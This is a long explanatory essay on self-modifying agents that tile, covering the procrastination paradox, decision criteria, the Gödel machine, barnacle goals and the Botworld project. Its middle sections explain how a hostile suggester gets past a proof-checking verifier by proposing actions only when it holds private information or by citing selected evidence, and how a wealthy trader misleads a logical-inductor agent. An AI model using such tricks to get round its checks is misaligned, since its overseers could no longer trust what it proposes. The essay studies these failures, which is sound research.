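A theory with its own soundness schema is inconsistent and can therefore prove anything, but the paradox also arises in consistent systems. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of theories that contain PA. If each theory proves the next one sound, the theories can be true only of a *nonstandard* number system, which contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "numbers" larger than all of these. In such a system, "the agent presses the button at some step" can be true because of a step with a nonstandard number, which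 the agent will never reach.

Herreshoff's series in the 2013 paper is of this kind. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an account of a later MIRI workshop, agents that use Herreshoff's series put off their goals forever, while agents that use Fallenstein's unknown number κ or the series of sound theories do not. The sound theories avoid the problem because if one of them proves that waiting will lead to someone pressing the button, then someone will press it.

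Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reconstructs it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same device. In an endless line of agents, each must press a button if the probability that a later agent will press it is less than 1, and may otherwise do as it likes. If the probability that a given agent or a later one presses were less than 1, the probability that a later one presses would also be less than 1. The given agent would then have to press, making the first probability 1, which is a contradiction. So the oracle must always answer that someone will press the button. But then no agent has to press it, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if none ever does.

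Commenters on that post doubted how much this matters. One pointed out that the reasoning is like a proof by induction without a base case. In a line of ten agents, the tenth has nobody to rely on and must press the button, so the other nine are right to wait. Another thought that agents could not keep leaving the button to the next one forever in real life, and that it was unreasonable to demand correct answers in infinite problems. The reply, which one commenter attributed to Soares, was that any human sees at once that the button has to be pressed now, so a formalism that doesn't reach this conclusion fails to capture something about good reasoning.

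As the doubters say, a deadline removes the paradox, but only if it appears in the agent's axioms. If the axioms leave the future open-ended, the agent can construct the same proof even on a planet that will be gone in a billion years, and it will keep waiting until then.

Discounting also removes it. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step from the moment it presses the button, and the steps are weighted 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Pressing now earns 2 in total. Waiting one step earns at most 1, so the agent can prove that waiting is worse without assuming anything about its future decisions. Fallenstein suggested a more general version for reflective oracles, in which sufficiently late actions can change utility only slightly.

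Discounting changes the agent's goal, however. One participant in the discussion asked whether a wonderful human civilisation could last for some finite time, then die, and be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. For an agent that discounts, the answer must be yes. With the weights above, everything after step 10 counts for less than 0.001 out of a possible 2, so the agent would accept a flood that began at step 11 and never ended in exchange for an improvement of 0.001 at step 0. With slower discounting, the agent would still accept such a trade, but only if the flood began later.

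## Why accept good enough, and what does that give up?

Both the goal-or-null criterion and the comparison with a fallback policy allow an agent to take an action without checking whether a better one is available. Textbook decision theory requires the best available action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose a weaker requirement because of what a parent would otherwise have to prove about its child.

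### What a parent would have to prove

Suppose a van has to visit 20 towns and end up where it started. Adding up 20 distances is enough to prove that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Proving that it is the shortest route requires ruling out all of the roughly 60 million billion others, though a clever method can rule out many of them at a time.

A threshold criterion requires the easy kind of proof, even when the agent is building a child. For each action the child takes at the floodgate, the parent needs only the fact that the child's verifier accepted a proof about that action. It needs no facts about the levers the child leaves alone.

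Suppose that parent and child both maximise, so each takes an action only if it has a proof that no other action would be better. The parent then faces two problems, even if it can trust all its child's proofs. First, the child may not find a proof that any particular lever is best. Under a threshold criterion, the parent can allow for this by counting inaction as acceptable, but a maximising parent can't count inaction as best. Second, the parent has to prove that no other option is better than building this child, and those options include building a child with a different suggester. This proof requires an upper limit on what the other child could achieve, and the parent can't find one by working out everything a cleverer agent would think of.

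Statements about actions the agent doesn't take cause a further problem. In ordinary logic, "if the child pulls lever 7, the valley floods" is true whenever the child does not pull lever 7, whatever the lever is connected to. This is harmless under a threshold criterion, which relies on such statements only for actions the agent takes. A maximiser needs them for every lever it rejects. If it could prove that it won't pull lever 7, it could also prove that pulling lever 7 would cause a flood, and treat this as its reason for not pulling it. Fallenstein and Soares avoid the problem by using a separate function, EU, that assigns a value to each action.

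Yudkowsky and Herreshoff saw no way to make the tiling proof work for maximisers. A meliorizing agent needs much less, because it compares only two plans and has to know something about only one option it doesn't take. The fallback theorem covers this kind of comparison, with the fallback policy as the current plan.

| Criterion | What the agent proves about an action | What a parent proves about a child |
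|---|---|---|
| Threshold | It meets a fixed standard | Whatever the child does, or fails to do, meets the standard |
| Meliorizing | It is better than the current plan, or at least as good | Building the child is better than the parent's current plan, or at least as good |
| Maximising | No alternative is better | Nothing else the parent could do, including building any other child, is better |

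### Maximising without proofs

One reader of the 2013 paper thought it gave up on maximising too easily. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but they can still maximise their expected winnings. Similarly, someone without time to compare every route could treat the length of the shortest one as an unknown quantity and choose whatever has the best expected result, taking into account the time spent computing.

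Demski and colleagues take a similar approach. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that maximize expected utility by choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations, and ask whether such an agent would ever strictly prefer to rewrite itself.

An agent that chooses its entire policy at once never needs to rewrite itself, provided that utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that involves a rewrite, another policy behaves identically without one and is therefore just as good. But this agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. Demski and colleagues consider such an agent unrealistic, because a powerful agent would have to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation.

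An agent that chooses its actions one at a time can settle on a poor combination. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, then forgets which one it pressed and has to press one again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, its best option is to press red this time too, so it can end up with $5 when $10 was available. Such an agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself, which is why the tiling results have to assume that the agent's choices are already well coordinated.

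The most ambitious of these theorems concerns an agent that knows it will pick the best action later, but not which action that will be. This fits the Vingean principle, but the proof also assumes that the agent's estimate of how well it will do is at least as high as it would be if it had already worked out the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". They also limit each rewrite to changing the agent's response to a single observation.

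So maximisers can tile, at least in a sketch, if they already know how good their future decisions will be. A parent at the floodgate doesn't know this about its child. The theorem also shows that the agent has no reason to change itself, whereas the question in 2013 was whether the floodgate parent could be allowed to build something better.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a program that rewrites itself only on proof of an improvement is Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*. As Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, describes it, the machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment, the utility function and the cost of computation. The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs about them, and it is looking for a proof of the *target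 theorem*:

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of leaving the code as it is.

Once the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher, whereas each decision by a suggester-verifier agent goes through a verifier that the suggester cannot change.

"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing to search for proofs. The target theorem therefore compares a rewrite with everything the unmodified machine would go on to find. Suppose the searcher finds a rewrite that doubles the machine's speed but also erases some useful data. If the machine would soon find the same speed-up without the erasure, waiting is better, and a sound theory can't prove otherwise. In *Gödel Machines*, an earlier paper on the design, Schmidhuber concludes that the strategy is not greedy, meaning that the machine doesn't accept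 a small improvement at the expense of a larger one.

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for a different one. This is little more than a restatement of the target theorem. Consistency isn't quite enough to guarantee it, since a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. The target theorems the machine proves must be true.

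Proving a target theorem at all is hard. Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to remain a suggester-verifier agent with the same fallback policy. To show that a rewrite beats this fallback, the machine needs an upper limit on what its own future searching would achieve. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents it from proving that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the searcher could prove a target theorem about any rewrite, and it might happen to pick the one that installs the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that rewriting now is better than continuing to search.

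Suppose a Gödel machine at the floodgate earns 0.4 per step, its searcher finds a rewrite that would earn 0.8, and the best possible policy earns 0.9. People who trust the axioms may be able to see that the machine would never find anything better than 0.8 on its own, and so should take the rewrite. But the machine can't rule out finding the 0.9 policy at the next step through a contradiction in its own theory. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which replaces > with ≥, doesn't help, because over a long enough lifetime 0.8 per step earns less than 0.9.

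A machine with a limited lifetime only has to rule out contradictions that it could reach in that time. In principle, it could list every proof short enough to find and check that none ends in 0 = 1, but making the list would take far longer than its lifetime.

Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion that the machine can't prove any action strictly better than its fallback is slightly too strong. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that earns nothing during a long initial set-up phase. If the maximum reward comes from pressing a lever over and over, a short proof can show that the machine should stop setting up and start pressing, because even the best policy, adopted later, would only press the same lever with less time left. The obstacle therefore doesn't apply when a rewrite is provably the best thing the machine could ever do, though such cases are not much use for a machine meant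 to improve itself by stages.

Another of Schmidhuber's examples is more doubtful. He writes that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast would surely be worth the small amount of time the change takes, and that this may be easy to prove without calculating either utility. But a faster searcher reaches its next rewrite sooner, which helps only if that rewrite is good. To show that it will be good, the machine would have to prove that the new searcher's proofs will have true conclusions, and Löb's theorem prevents this when the new searcher uses the same theory.

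Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, and that one can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. He adds that humans can't do much either if no proof exists. That is a fair reply about hard mathematical problems, but not about this obstacle. People outside the machine can justify a rewrite by trusting the machine's axioms, but the machine can't use that argument about itself.

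Fallenstein and Soares's agents avoid the problem because their fallback can be simple. "Leave the gate half open" is worth 0.4 whether or not the agent's theory is consistent, so the agent only needs to prove that a child will earn at least 0.45. In exchange, it gives up the claim that its choice is better than anything it might have found later.

### What a fixed bound permits

A threshold criterion treats everything above the bound as equally acceptable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the problem with an agent that requires an expected utility of at least 2 × 10¹⁵ and has found a plan worth 10¹⁶. The agent could simply carry out the plan. It could also carry it out with a probability of 30%, do something worthless with a probability of 60%, and cause a loss of 10¹⁶ with a probability of 10%. The expected utility of this mixture is

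0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵,

which is exactly the bound, so the mixture passes.

The criterion permits even worse mixtures. Without the worthless act, the agent could combine a 60% chance of the good plan with a 40% chance of the loss, and the expected utility would still be 2 × 10¹⁵. The criterion gives the agent no reason to prefer such a gamble, but the suggester, which nobody has to trust, chooses what to propose.

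Raising the bound reduces the waste. With a bound of 9 × 10¹⁵, the agent can accept at most a 5% chance of the loss, and with a bound of 10¹⁶ it can't accept any. But to set the bound that high, the designers have to know what the best plan is worth before the agent has found it. If they guess even slightly too high, no plan passes and the agent never acts.

The goal-or-null criterion blocks these gambles but allows another kind of waste. If G is "at least a thousand people survive", a plan that provably saves a thousand people meets the criterion just as well as one that provably saves a million.

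### Agents that never act

An agent that never does anything satisfies "∅ or G", and so can a long line of its descendants. Each agent can prove that the outcome will be ∅ or G, build the next agent, and do nothing else.

Unlike the agents in the procrastination paradox, these agents reason correctly, because they only have to show that nobody will flood the valley and never conclude that anybody will close the gate.

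The designers could tell the agent to prefer actions that provably reach G, and to build a child only when it can't find any. The agent would then not ignore an action it knows to be good, but the child might still never find one. Whether it does depends on the suggester, which the designers can choose for ordinary reasons, such as a good record on similar problems.

Relying on an unproven suggester is sensible if missed opportunities are cheap. They may not be. Suppose the water behind the gate is rising, and the half-open gate will give way at midnight and flood the valley. It is no longer clear what ∅ should mean:

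- If ∅ means that the valley stays dry, doing nothing does not lead to ∅. An agent whose verifier rejects every proposal will then break the guarantee.
- If ∅ means that the agent itself has changed nothing, doing nothing always leads to ∅. The agent keeps the guarantee and the valley floods.

Fallenstein and Soares recommend "do nothing" as a starting point because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. They don't expect that any fallback policy people could write down would solve the world's most pressing problems. Doing nothing is a good defence when the agent is the main source of danger, but it does little about dangers that are already on their way.

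The fallback comparison offers little protection here because doing nothing ends in a flood. A lever with only a 2% chance of closing the gate passes, even if the agent could have found one with a 99% chance by searching for another minute. Under the goal-or-null criterion, the agent couldn't pull either lever, because neither is certain to work.

### Barnacles

A child can also carry extra aims that its parent never had. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call such an addition a *barnacle*. Let B be any condition at all, for example that the floodgate is painted red, and suppose the child takes an action b only given a proof of

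b → (∅ ∨ (G ∧ B)).

The parent's goal is only G, but it can approve this child. "G and B" implies G, so any action that leads to ∅ or "G and B" also leads to ∅ or G. Given the usual soundness step, this is enough to satisfy the parent's criterion.

The stricter test allows nothing that the original criterion would have forbidden, but it also rules out useful options. If the child knows how to close the gate but has no red paint, it has to leave the gate half open. If B is impossible to achieve, the child can act on the gate only in ways that leave everything as it was.

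B can also influence which acceptable actions the child chooses. If G leaves out something valuable, a suggester that picks levers at random might occasionally damage it. If B happens to require that damage, every successful action will cause it. The original criterion would have allowed each of those actions too, so the guarantee still holds, but the result is worse.

Barnacles are also hard to remove. When the child considers building a grandchild, it needs a proof that the outcome will be ∅ or "G and B". It can't prove this about a grandchild that aims only at G, since that grandchild might close the gate without painting it. But it can approve a grandchild that keeps B and adds a further condition. Over many generations, the agents may collect a long list of irrelevant conditions that they must meet before they can close the gate.

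The numerical version is also open to barnacles. Suppose a child requires a proof that an action is at least as good as its fallback according to both the parent's utility function and some other utility function. Any action that passes both tests also passes the parent's, so the successor argument still holds.

A maximiser would refuse any barnacle, or extra aim, that lowered its utility, because the same child without the barnacle would be better. A Gödel machine applies a similar test. Schmidhuber argues that before the machine could replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises enormous rewards, it would have to prove the replacement useful according to its present utility function. An extra aim could still come packaged with a real improvement, such as a faster proof searcher. The target theorem would then require proof that accepting the package is better than waiting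 for the faster searcher alone, whereas a threshold criterion would require only that the package meet the threshold.

### The asteroid

Meliorizing removes some of the waste. An agent that has adopted the plan worth 10¹⁶ won't exchange it for a gamble worth 2 × 10¹⁵, and the designers don't have to guess how good the best plan will be. But problems arise earlier, while the agent's current plan is still poor and almost anything looks like an improvement.

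Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent built to save humanity from an asteroid. Its initial plan is to do nothing. The first alternative it considers is to save a thousand people immediately and then shut down. This is better than doing nothing, so the agent does it. It never looks for a way to deflect the asteroid, and billions of people die.

Even a one-in-a-million chance that further searching would save eight billion people would have been worth 8,000 lives on average, eight times what the first plan saved. The comparison left this out because its "do nothing" option did not include searching for something better. The order of the proposals therefore decided the result. If deflecting the asteroid had come up first, the agent would have rejected the plan to save a thousand people. An untrustworthy suggester can exploit this by offering a small, irreversible improvement first.

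The damage comes from the shutdown, because an agent that saved a thousand people and kept working could still find a way to deflect the asteroid later. Many changes are reversible, and Schmidhuber's earlier learning programs made use of this by periodically undoing self-modifications that experience had not shown to speed up their rewards. An agent can risk trying the first improvement it finds if it can return to its previous state, but it cannot undo its own permanent shutdown.

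The Gödel machine's target theorem is meant to prevent this mistake by including what the machine would find if it kept searching. But the machine would then have to prove an upper limit on its own future discoveries, which it generally can't do. The agent may therefore be unable to approve anything if the comparison includes future searching, but may throw away its best chance if it doesn't. Designers could try to avoid both outcomes with a fallback such as "keep searching until an hour before impact, then save whoever can be saved". They would still need to estimate how likely the search is to succeed, and past experience can support such an estimate but can't prove it.

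The same question arises for programs that rewrite themselves without proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, discuss coding agents that edit their own code and build new versions from the ones that score highest on programming tests. They question the assumption that a higher score now means better self-modifications later. A version that performs well may be a poor starting point for the next one, just as an agent that saves a thousand people has done well but shouldn't stop there.

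Yudkowsky and Herreshoff knew of no criterion they considered satisfactory. They end their 2013 paper by admitting that nobody understands, even in outline, how a rational agent that reasons with probabilities should pursue its goals.

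## Why can bad suggestions do harm once probabilities enter?

An agent acting outside a computer chip can rarely prove that an action will reach its goal, so it would be useful to let the suggester prove only that the action is good on average. The verifier could check such a proof just as easily, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the agent could then no longer let an untrusted suggester choose which actions to propose.

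### Facts left out of a proof

The verifier Δ can be small because proofs are easier to check than to find. According to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, an untrusted suggester Σ is harmless because logic is *monotonic*, meaning that a conclusion, once proved, remains provable when any further true fact is added. If T proves A → C, it also proves (A ∧ B) → C, whatever B is.

This matters because Σ may leave relevant information out of its proof. Suppose the floodgate has forty sensors, and Σ proves from the water gauge alone that lever 41 closes the gate. Δ doesn't need to check the other thirty-nine, because information that Σ omits can't invalidate the proof. The axioms imply that the lever works whenever the water is low, so if another sensor shows a log under the gate, either the log makes no difference or one of the axioms is false.

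Monotonicity also lets a successor safely act on facts its parent lacked. The successor uses a sensor reading s as a premise and proves (s ∧ b) → (∅ ∨ G). Suppose an action pays $50 if a coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. Doing nothing pays $20 and counts as ∅, and G is receiving more than $20. The parent can't see the coin, so it can't prove that the action leads to ∅ or G. But it can build a child with a camera. If the coin shows heads, the child's suggester can prove (heads ∧ b) → G, and the child earns $50. If it shows tails, no such proof exists, so the child does nothing.

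As with the water gauge, the parent can approve this child without knowing the reading in advance if the camera is accurate. But Δ must read the camera directly rather than rely on Σ for the reading, because Σ could output "heads" every time.

A hostile Σ could still stay silent when the coin shows heads, but the child would then earn $20, no less than it would without a suggester.

### A coin only the suggester has seen

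Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's counterexample uses the same payoffs with a different criterion. The agent may now take any action whose expected utility is above $20. Only Σ can see the coin, and all Δ knows is that the coin is fair. The expected payoff of the action is

0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30,

which the paper misprints as $25. Either figure is above $20, so the action passes. If Σ proposes it only when the coin has landed tails, the agent gets $10 every time it acts.

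Suppose this happens over a hundred rounds, with fifty heads and fifty tails, and doing nothing still pays $20. The agent earns $10 in each of the fifty rounds when Σ proposes the action and $20 in each of the others, which averages $15. This is less than the $20 per round it would have earned with no suggester. Always taking the action would have averaged $30.

Every proof that Σ submitted was correct, and checking each one took one line of arithmetic. But "this action is worth $30 on average" is true only relative to what Δ knows. It becomes false once we add the fact that the coin landed tails, and Σ chooses to speak exactly when Δ lacks that fact.

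The thought experiment in which greedy or hostile humans supply the proofs also fails under an expected-utility criterion. These humans can do harm just by looking at the coin before deciding whether to submit a proposal, whereas what they knew didn't matter under the goal-or-null criterion.

Σ can also mislead Δ by selecting from evidence that Δ could have examined. Suppose ten gauges measure the water at the floodgate. Each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and high and low water were equally likely beforehand. Nine gauges show high water and one shows low. If Σ cites only the low reading, Δ can correctly calculate from it an 80% probability that the water is low. Given all ten readings, the odds are about 65,000 to 1 that the water is high. If lever 41 closes the gate at low water but floods the valley at high water, Δ would conclude from the one reading that pulling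 the lever will probably close the gate, when it will almost certainly flood the valley.

To prevent this, Δ would have to require every calculation to use all the available evidence. A logical proof can use one sensor and ignore the rest, but an expected utility calculation has to account for every sensor, including those that turn out not to matter.

### What a proposal reveals

One objection to the coin example is that the agent knows it is about to take the action and should factor that in. If it would take the action only when the coin shows tails, the expected payoff given that it takes the action is $10, so the action fails the test.

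Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered this objection but did not think that it rescued the design. To make the adjustment, the agent needs to know when Σ tends to make proposals. Suppose it gives a probability of h to Σ being hostile and proposing the action only on tails, and otherwise expects Σ to propose it in every round. The expected payoff, given that Σ has made the proposal, is then

(30 − 25h) / (1 − h/2).

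This is above $20 only when h is less than two-thirds. It is about $23 at h = 0.5 and about $17 at h = 0.8. Whether the agent should act therefore depends on what it believes about Σ, which the design was supposed to make irrelevant. A clever Σ could also exploit this by proposing the action in every round until the agent trusted it, and then becoming selective.

The adjustment also requires a particular way of evaluating actions. In Soares's causal-graph version, the agent evaluates an action as if it had been set from outside, ignoring whatever led the agent to choose it. Such an agent gives the coin an even chance of having landed heads, even if it knows that Σ is hostile.

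### Observing everything that matters

The 2013 paper fixes the problem by making the strong assumption that the agent has already observed every variable correlated with utility, so Σ can no longer take advantage of anything Δ doesn't know. If the agent has observed that the coin landed tails, the expected payoff is $10, and Δ rejects the action.

This requirement is very demanding. At the floodgate, the agent would need to have observed things such as the water level, the rust on the chain, what each lever is connected to, and whether anyone is standing downstream. An agent that had seen all this would have little uncertainty left, and uncertainty was the reason for using probabilities.

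A weaker condition would be enough to stop the coin trick. Let s be everything the agent has observed. For every further fact x that could influence what Σ proposes, we need

E[U | s, b, x] = E[U | s, b],

so that learning x would not change the expected utility of b. This allows for a coin that somebody tosses after Σ has made its proposal, as long as Σ can't predict or influence the toss. It also allows for the cosmic ray that might flip a bit in the register game, since Σ presumably doesn't know when one is coming.

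But someone then has to establish both that Σ can't bypass Δ and what Σ doesn't know. The second is likely to get harder as Σ becomes more intelligent, because it can infer more from the same clues. For example, it might guess from a slight flicker in its power supply that the pumps are running and the water is high.

### What the 2014 suggester can see

Fallenstein and Soares's version isn't vulnerable to the same trick, even though it compares expected utilities. In their model, the agent's action depends only on its observation o, and the expected utility EU(o, a) already takes o into account. If o includes the result of the coin flip, Δ uses that result when it evaluates the proposal. Otherwise, Σ has to make the same proposal whether the coin lands heads or tails.

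Now suppose a successor's suggester can see the coin, but the coin is not part of the successor's official observation o′. The successor's fallback is to do nothing, for $20. The action still appears to be worth $30, so it passes, and the parent concludes that the successor will do at least as well as its fallback. But a hostile suggester brings the average down to $15. The accounting assumption fails because it treats the successor's action as depending only on o′ when calculating the value of building the successor.

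Adding the coin to o′ repairs the argument. Δ then rejects the action on tails, because $10 is less than $20. Σ can still withhold the action on heads, but the agent then gets its fallback, so it never does worse than $20. The model therefore avoids the counterexample by ruling out private information. This condition is less demanding than the 2013 patch, because the agent can leave many things unobserved as long as Σ hasn't observed them either.

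But information can get into Σ without a sensor. Suppose Σ's author knows that the coin has landed tails and writes a program that always proposes the action. The program has no access to the coin, but its code depends on what the author knew. EU(o, a) doesn't account for this. To rule it out, the designers would have to know that nobody who worked on Σ had relevant knowledge missing from o, which is hard to know if Σ can come from anyone.

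The repair also enlarges the trusted part of the agent. If Σ has a camera with a million pixels, o has to include all of them, and the definition of EU has to specify what every possible image implies about the world. In the logical version, the axioms only have to support whatever proofs Σ finds.

Mathematical knowledge is less dangerous in this model. Suppose the action pays $50 if the trillionth binary digit of π is 1 and $10 if it is 0. Σ could calculate the digit without a sensor. But if the definition of EU gives mathematical facts their actual values, the action's expected utility is either $50 or $10, even if nobody knows which. If it is $10, no sound theory can prove that it is at least $20. Σ has to include the calculation of the digit in its proof, and Δ can check it.

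The agent loses this protection if it also assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. An agent that considers the digit equally likely to be 0 or 1 values the action at $30, and a Σ that has calculated the digit can propose the action only when the digit is 0. Σ then has private information just because it has thought for longer than Δ, and the reason for having a separate suggester was that it could think of things Δ couldn't.

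### Probabilities and Löb's theorem

Probabilities do help with a different problem, the Löbian obstacle. In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong showed that the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem fails.

Löb's theorem can fail when "provable" is replaced by "likely", meaning that a statement has probability at least 0.9. Suppose a system can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and that 0 = 1 is false with probability 1. It can then prove that 0 = 1 is not likely. It can therefore also prove "if 0 = 1 is likely, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the system would have to prove 0 = 1, which it doesn't. The same argument doesn't work for provability, because a proof that 0 = 1 is false doesn't rule out a proof that it is true. To rule that out, the system would have to prove its own consistency.

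For the probabilistic systems Armstrong had in mind, the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". These systems can know their own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The argument might therefore show only that φ follows if L has a probability of at least 0.91, which doesn't imply L, the statement that φ follows if L has a probability of at least 0.9.

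This removes a barrier but doesn't supply an agent. When Yudkowsky announced Christiano's probabilistic system in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he warned that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Resolving it would take a version of the theory that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

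Trusting a successor to calculate probabilities correctly also doesn't prevent harm from bad suggestions. The parent can agree that the coin action is worth $30 on average, but the successor still loses money if its suggester chooses when to propose the action.

### A market of untrusted traders

Later attempts used *logical inductors*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its probabilities are like prices in a market where many programs, called traders, bet on which statements are true. Nobody needs to trust the traders individually, because those that keep losing bets run out of money and stop affecting the prices.

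Traders' losses are not a reliable probabilistic substitute for the proof checker in the suggester-verifier design. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how a single trader that starts with most of the wealth can mislead an agent indefinitely. Suppose pulling a lever would pay $50 and leaving it alone pays $20. The trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it pulls the lever and $20 if it doesn't. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent leaves the lever alone. The second bet is correct, and the first is void because the agent never pulled the lever, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

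A common remedy is to make the agent explore by occasionally taking a random action. If it sometimes pulled the lever, the trader would lose its bet. But exploration creates a difficulty for tiling. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, published in August 2018 by a researcher who posts as Diffractor, argues that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same. The argument relies on the later agent picking whatever looks best, which an agent that explores sometimes doesn't do. Yet without exploration, the agent's estimates for actions it never takes can be nonsense.

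Diffractor's argument has four main assumptions:

- The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the particular action the agent will take.
- The environment is fair, so finding out which kind of agent chose an action is not bad news about the action's result.
- The agent can work out what any rival policy would do next.
- The agent trusts its future estimates, even on the supposition that it will take a particular action.

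The first assumption can fail for some ways of evaluating actions. In matching pennies against a perfect predictor, the agent always loses. An agent that works out afterward what the other choice would have earned may come to value heads and tails at 0.5 each, but "I take an action" at 0. An agent that conditions on its own choice values all three at 0, so it satisfies the assumption.

The assumption about rival policies is closest to the problem of the suggester. Diffractor imagines an environment that rewards the agent for performing the "hamster dance". The agent isn't sure of the steps, but another policy knows them. "Move your left arm" then has a lower expected utility than "do whatever the dance policy does next", even if the next step is to move the left arm. A well-informed policy's choice of an action is evidence that the action is good, just as a proposal from the hostile Σ in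 the coin example is evidence that it is bad.

If the agent can compute the policy's next move, it can copy the move without handing over control. But that requires running every rival policy, so the agent has to be more powerful than all of them, and the design was supposed to allow suggesters far more intelligent than the verifier. A June 2018 result had a similar limitation. It showed that a logical inductor eventually trusts its own choices more than any sequence of actions it can efficiently calculate, but it covered only a fixed number of steps and did not cover policies that respond to their surroundings.

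Commenters on the August post questioned the assumption about trusting future estimates. One noted that logical inductors don't always become certain of true statements, even in the limit. Diffractor replied that the argument required this trust only for facts settled by the time of the later decision, such as which action the agent had taken, but then admitted being less confident in the assumption than before. The proof also requires exact equalities that logical inductors only approach over time.

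### Maximisers without a suggester

The 2025 theorems by Demski and colleagues concern agents that take the action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand, a rule called *updateless decision theory* that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Besides the limit on each rewrite and the assumptions about what the agent knows of its later choices, the most ambitious theorem has two more assumptions:

- Rewriting itself to press the green button tomorrow is worth the same to the agent as pretending to rewrite itself and pressing the green button anyway.
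- The action that looks best at the later decision, considered alone, is also part of the best combination of earlier and later actions.

Rewrites also have to be certain to work, so the theorem doesn't cover the failed installations that the 2014 version allowed for.

None of this makes an untrusted suggester safe to use, since the agent has no separate suggester or verifier. It compares all the actions available to it, so nobody else chooses which ones it considers. Its memory counts as part of its observation, so its decision takes into account everything it remembers. These assumptions remove the conditions the coin trick needs, but they provide no defence when those conditions hold.

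Demski and colleagues point out that when an agent has limited time to think, its knowledge depends on which consequences of its observations it has worked out, as well as on the observations themselves. They suggest replacing the observation with a full description of the agent's beliefs. But a logical inductor has beliefs about only a limited number of statements at any time, and a statement describing all of those beliefs is much longer than any of them. Demski and colleagues describe a construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this, though other problems remain. For a suggester-verifier agent with limited time to think, "Σ knows nothing that the agent hasn't observed" would be hard to define, let alone prove.

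By June 2026, Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, had posted a follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*. It weakens the assumption that the agent can estimate the value of its later choices perfectly. If the estimate is too low by at most ε, the agent values rewriting itself at most ε more than its best alternative. Ed shows that, for a certain kind of learning agent, the average error over many rounds approaches zero, so any average preference for rewriting itself also approaches zero.

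The average rate of mistakes can approach zero even if the mistakes never stop. An agent that makes a mistake only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million rounds, or one in a thousand, and the rate keeps falling. That is good enough for many small decisions, but a self-modifying agent might make an irreversible mistake in any of those rounds.

Ed's results need further conditions. One option is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation tells it nothing about its choice in another. Another is to settle for the best policy within a restricted set. The most general result does neither, but requires the agent to try every combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent can test the behaviour a rewrite would produce without carrying out the rewrite, but at the floodgate it would still have to pull the levers that flood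 the valley.

The learning agent in Ed's paper contains something like an untrusted suggester. It considers many hypotheses, each recommending actions and promising a reward. The agent tests them by following their recommendations, and it can ignore a hypothesis once its rewards have fallen far enough short of its promises. Ed uses this method to show that the agent learns, not to defend against hostile proposals, but it would also catch the suggester with the coin. Each proposal promises $30 and delivers $10, so after ten of them the suggester is $200 short of what it promised, and the agent has lost $100 compared with doing nothing. The agent therefore has to accept some bad outcomes before it can identify a bad suggester, whereas a proof checker rejects a bad proposal before the agent acts on it.

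## How close has anyone come to building one?

In 2015, Ramana Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge, and Benja Fallenstein set out to turn the suggester-verifier design into a working program. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, recommended a grant of $36,750. Kumar and Fallenstein explained in their proposal that the ways around the Löbian obstacle existed only as pen-and-paper proofs, and that software for formal reasoning supported self-reference too poorly for anyone to try them out easily. They wanted to find out whether the details worked and how hard it was to make them work.

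### A robot in Botworld

The agent was meant to operate in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. Botworld's rules are exact, so Kumar and Fallenstein could state them all in formal logic, which nobody can do for a real floodgate. The task was to build a robot that could rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" might mean that a particular robot survives. A successor could also raise the minimum utility it required.

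The robot's program has four steps:

1. Run the default policy to get a default command.
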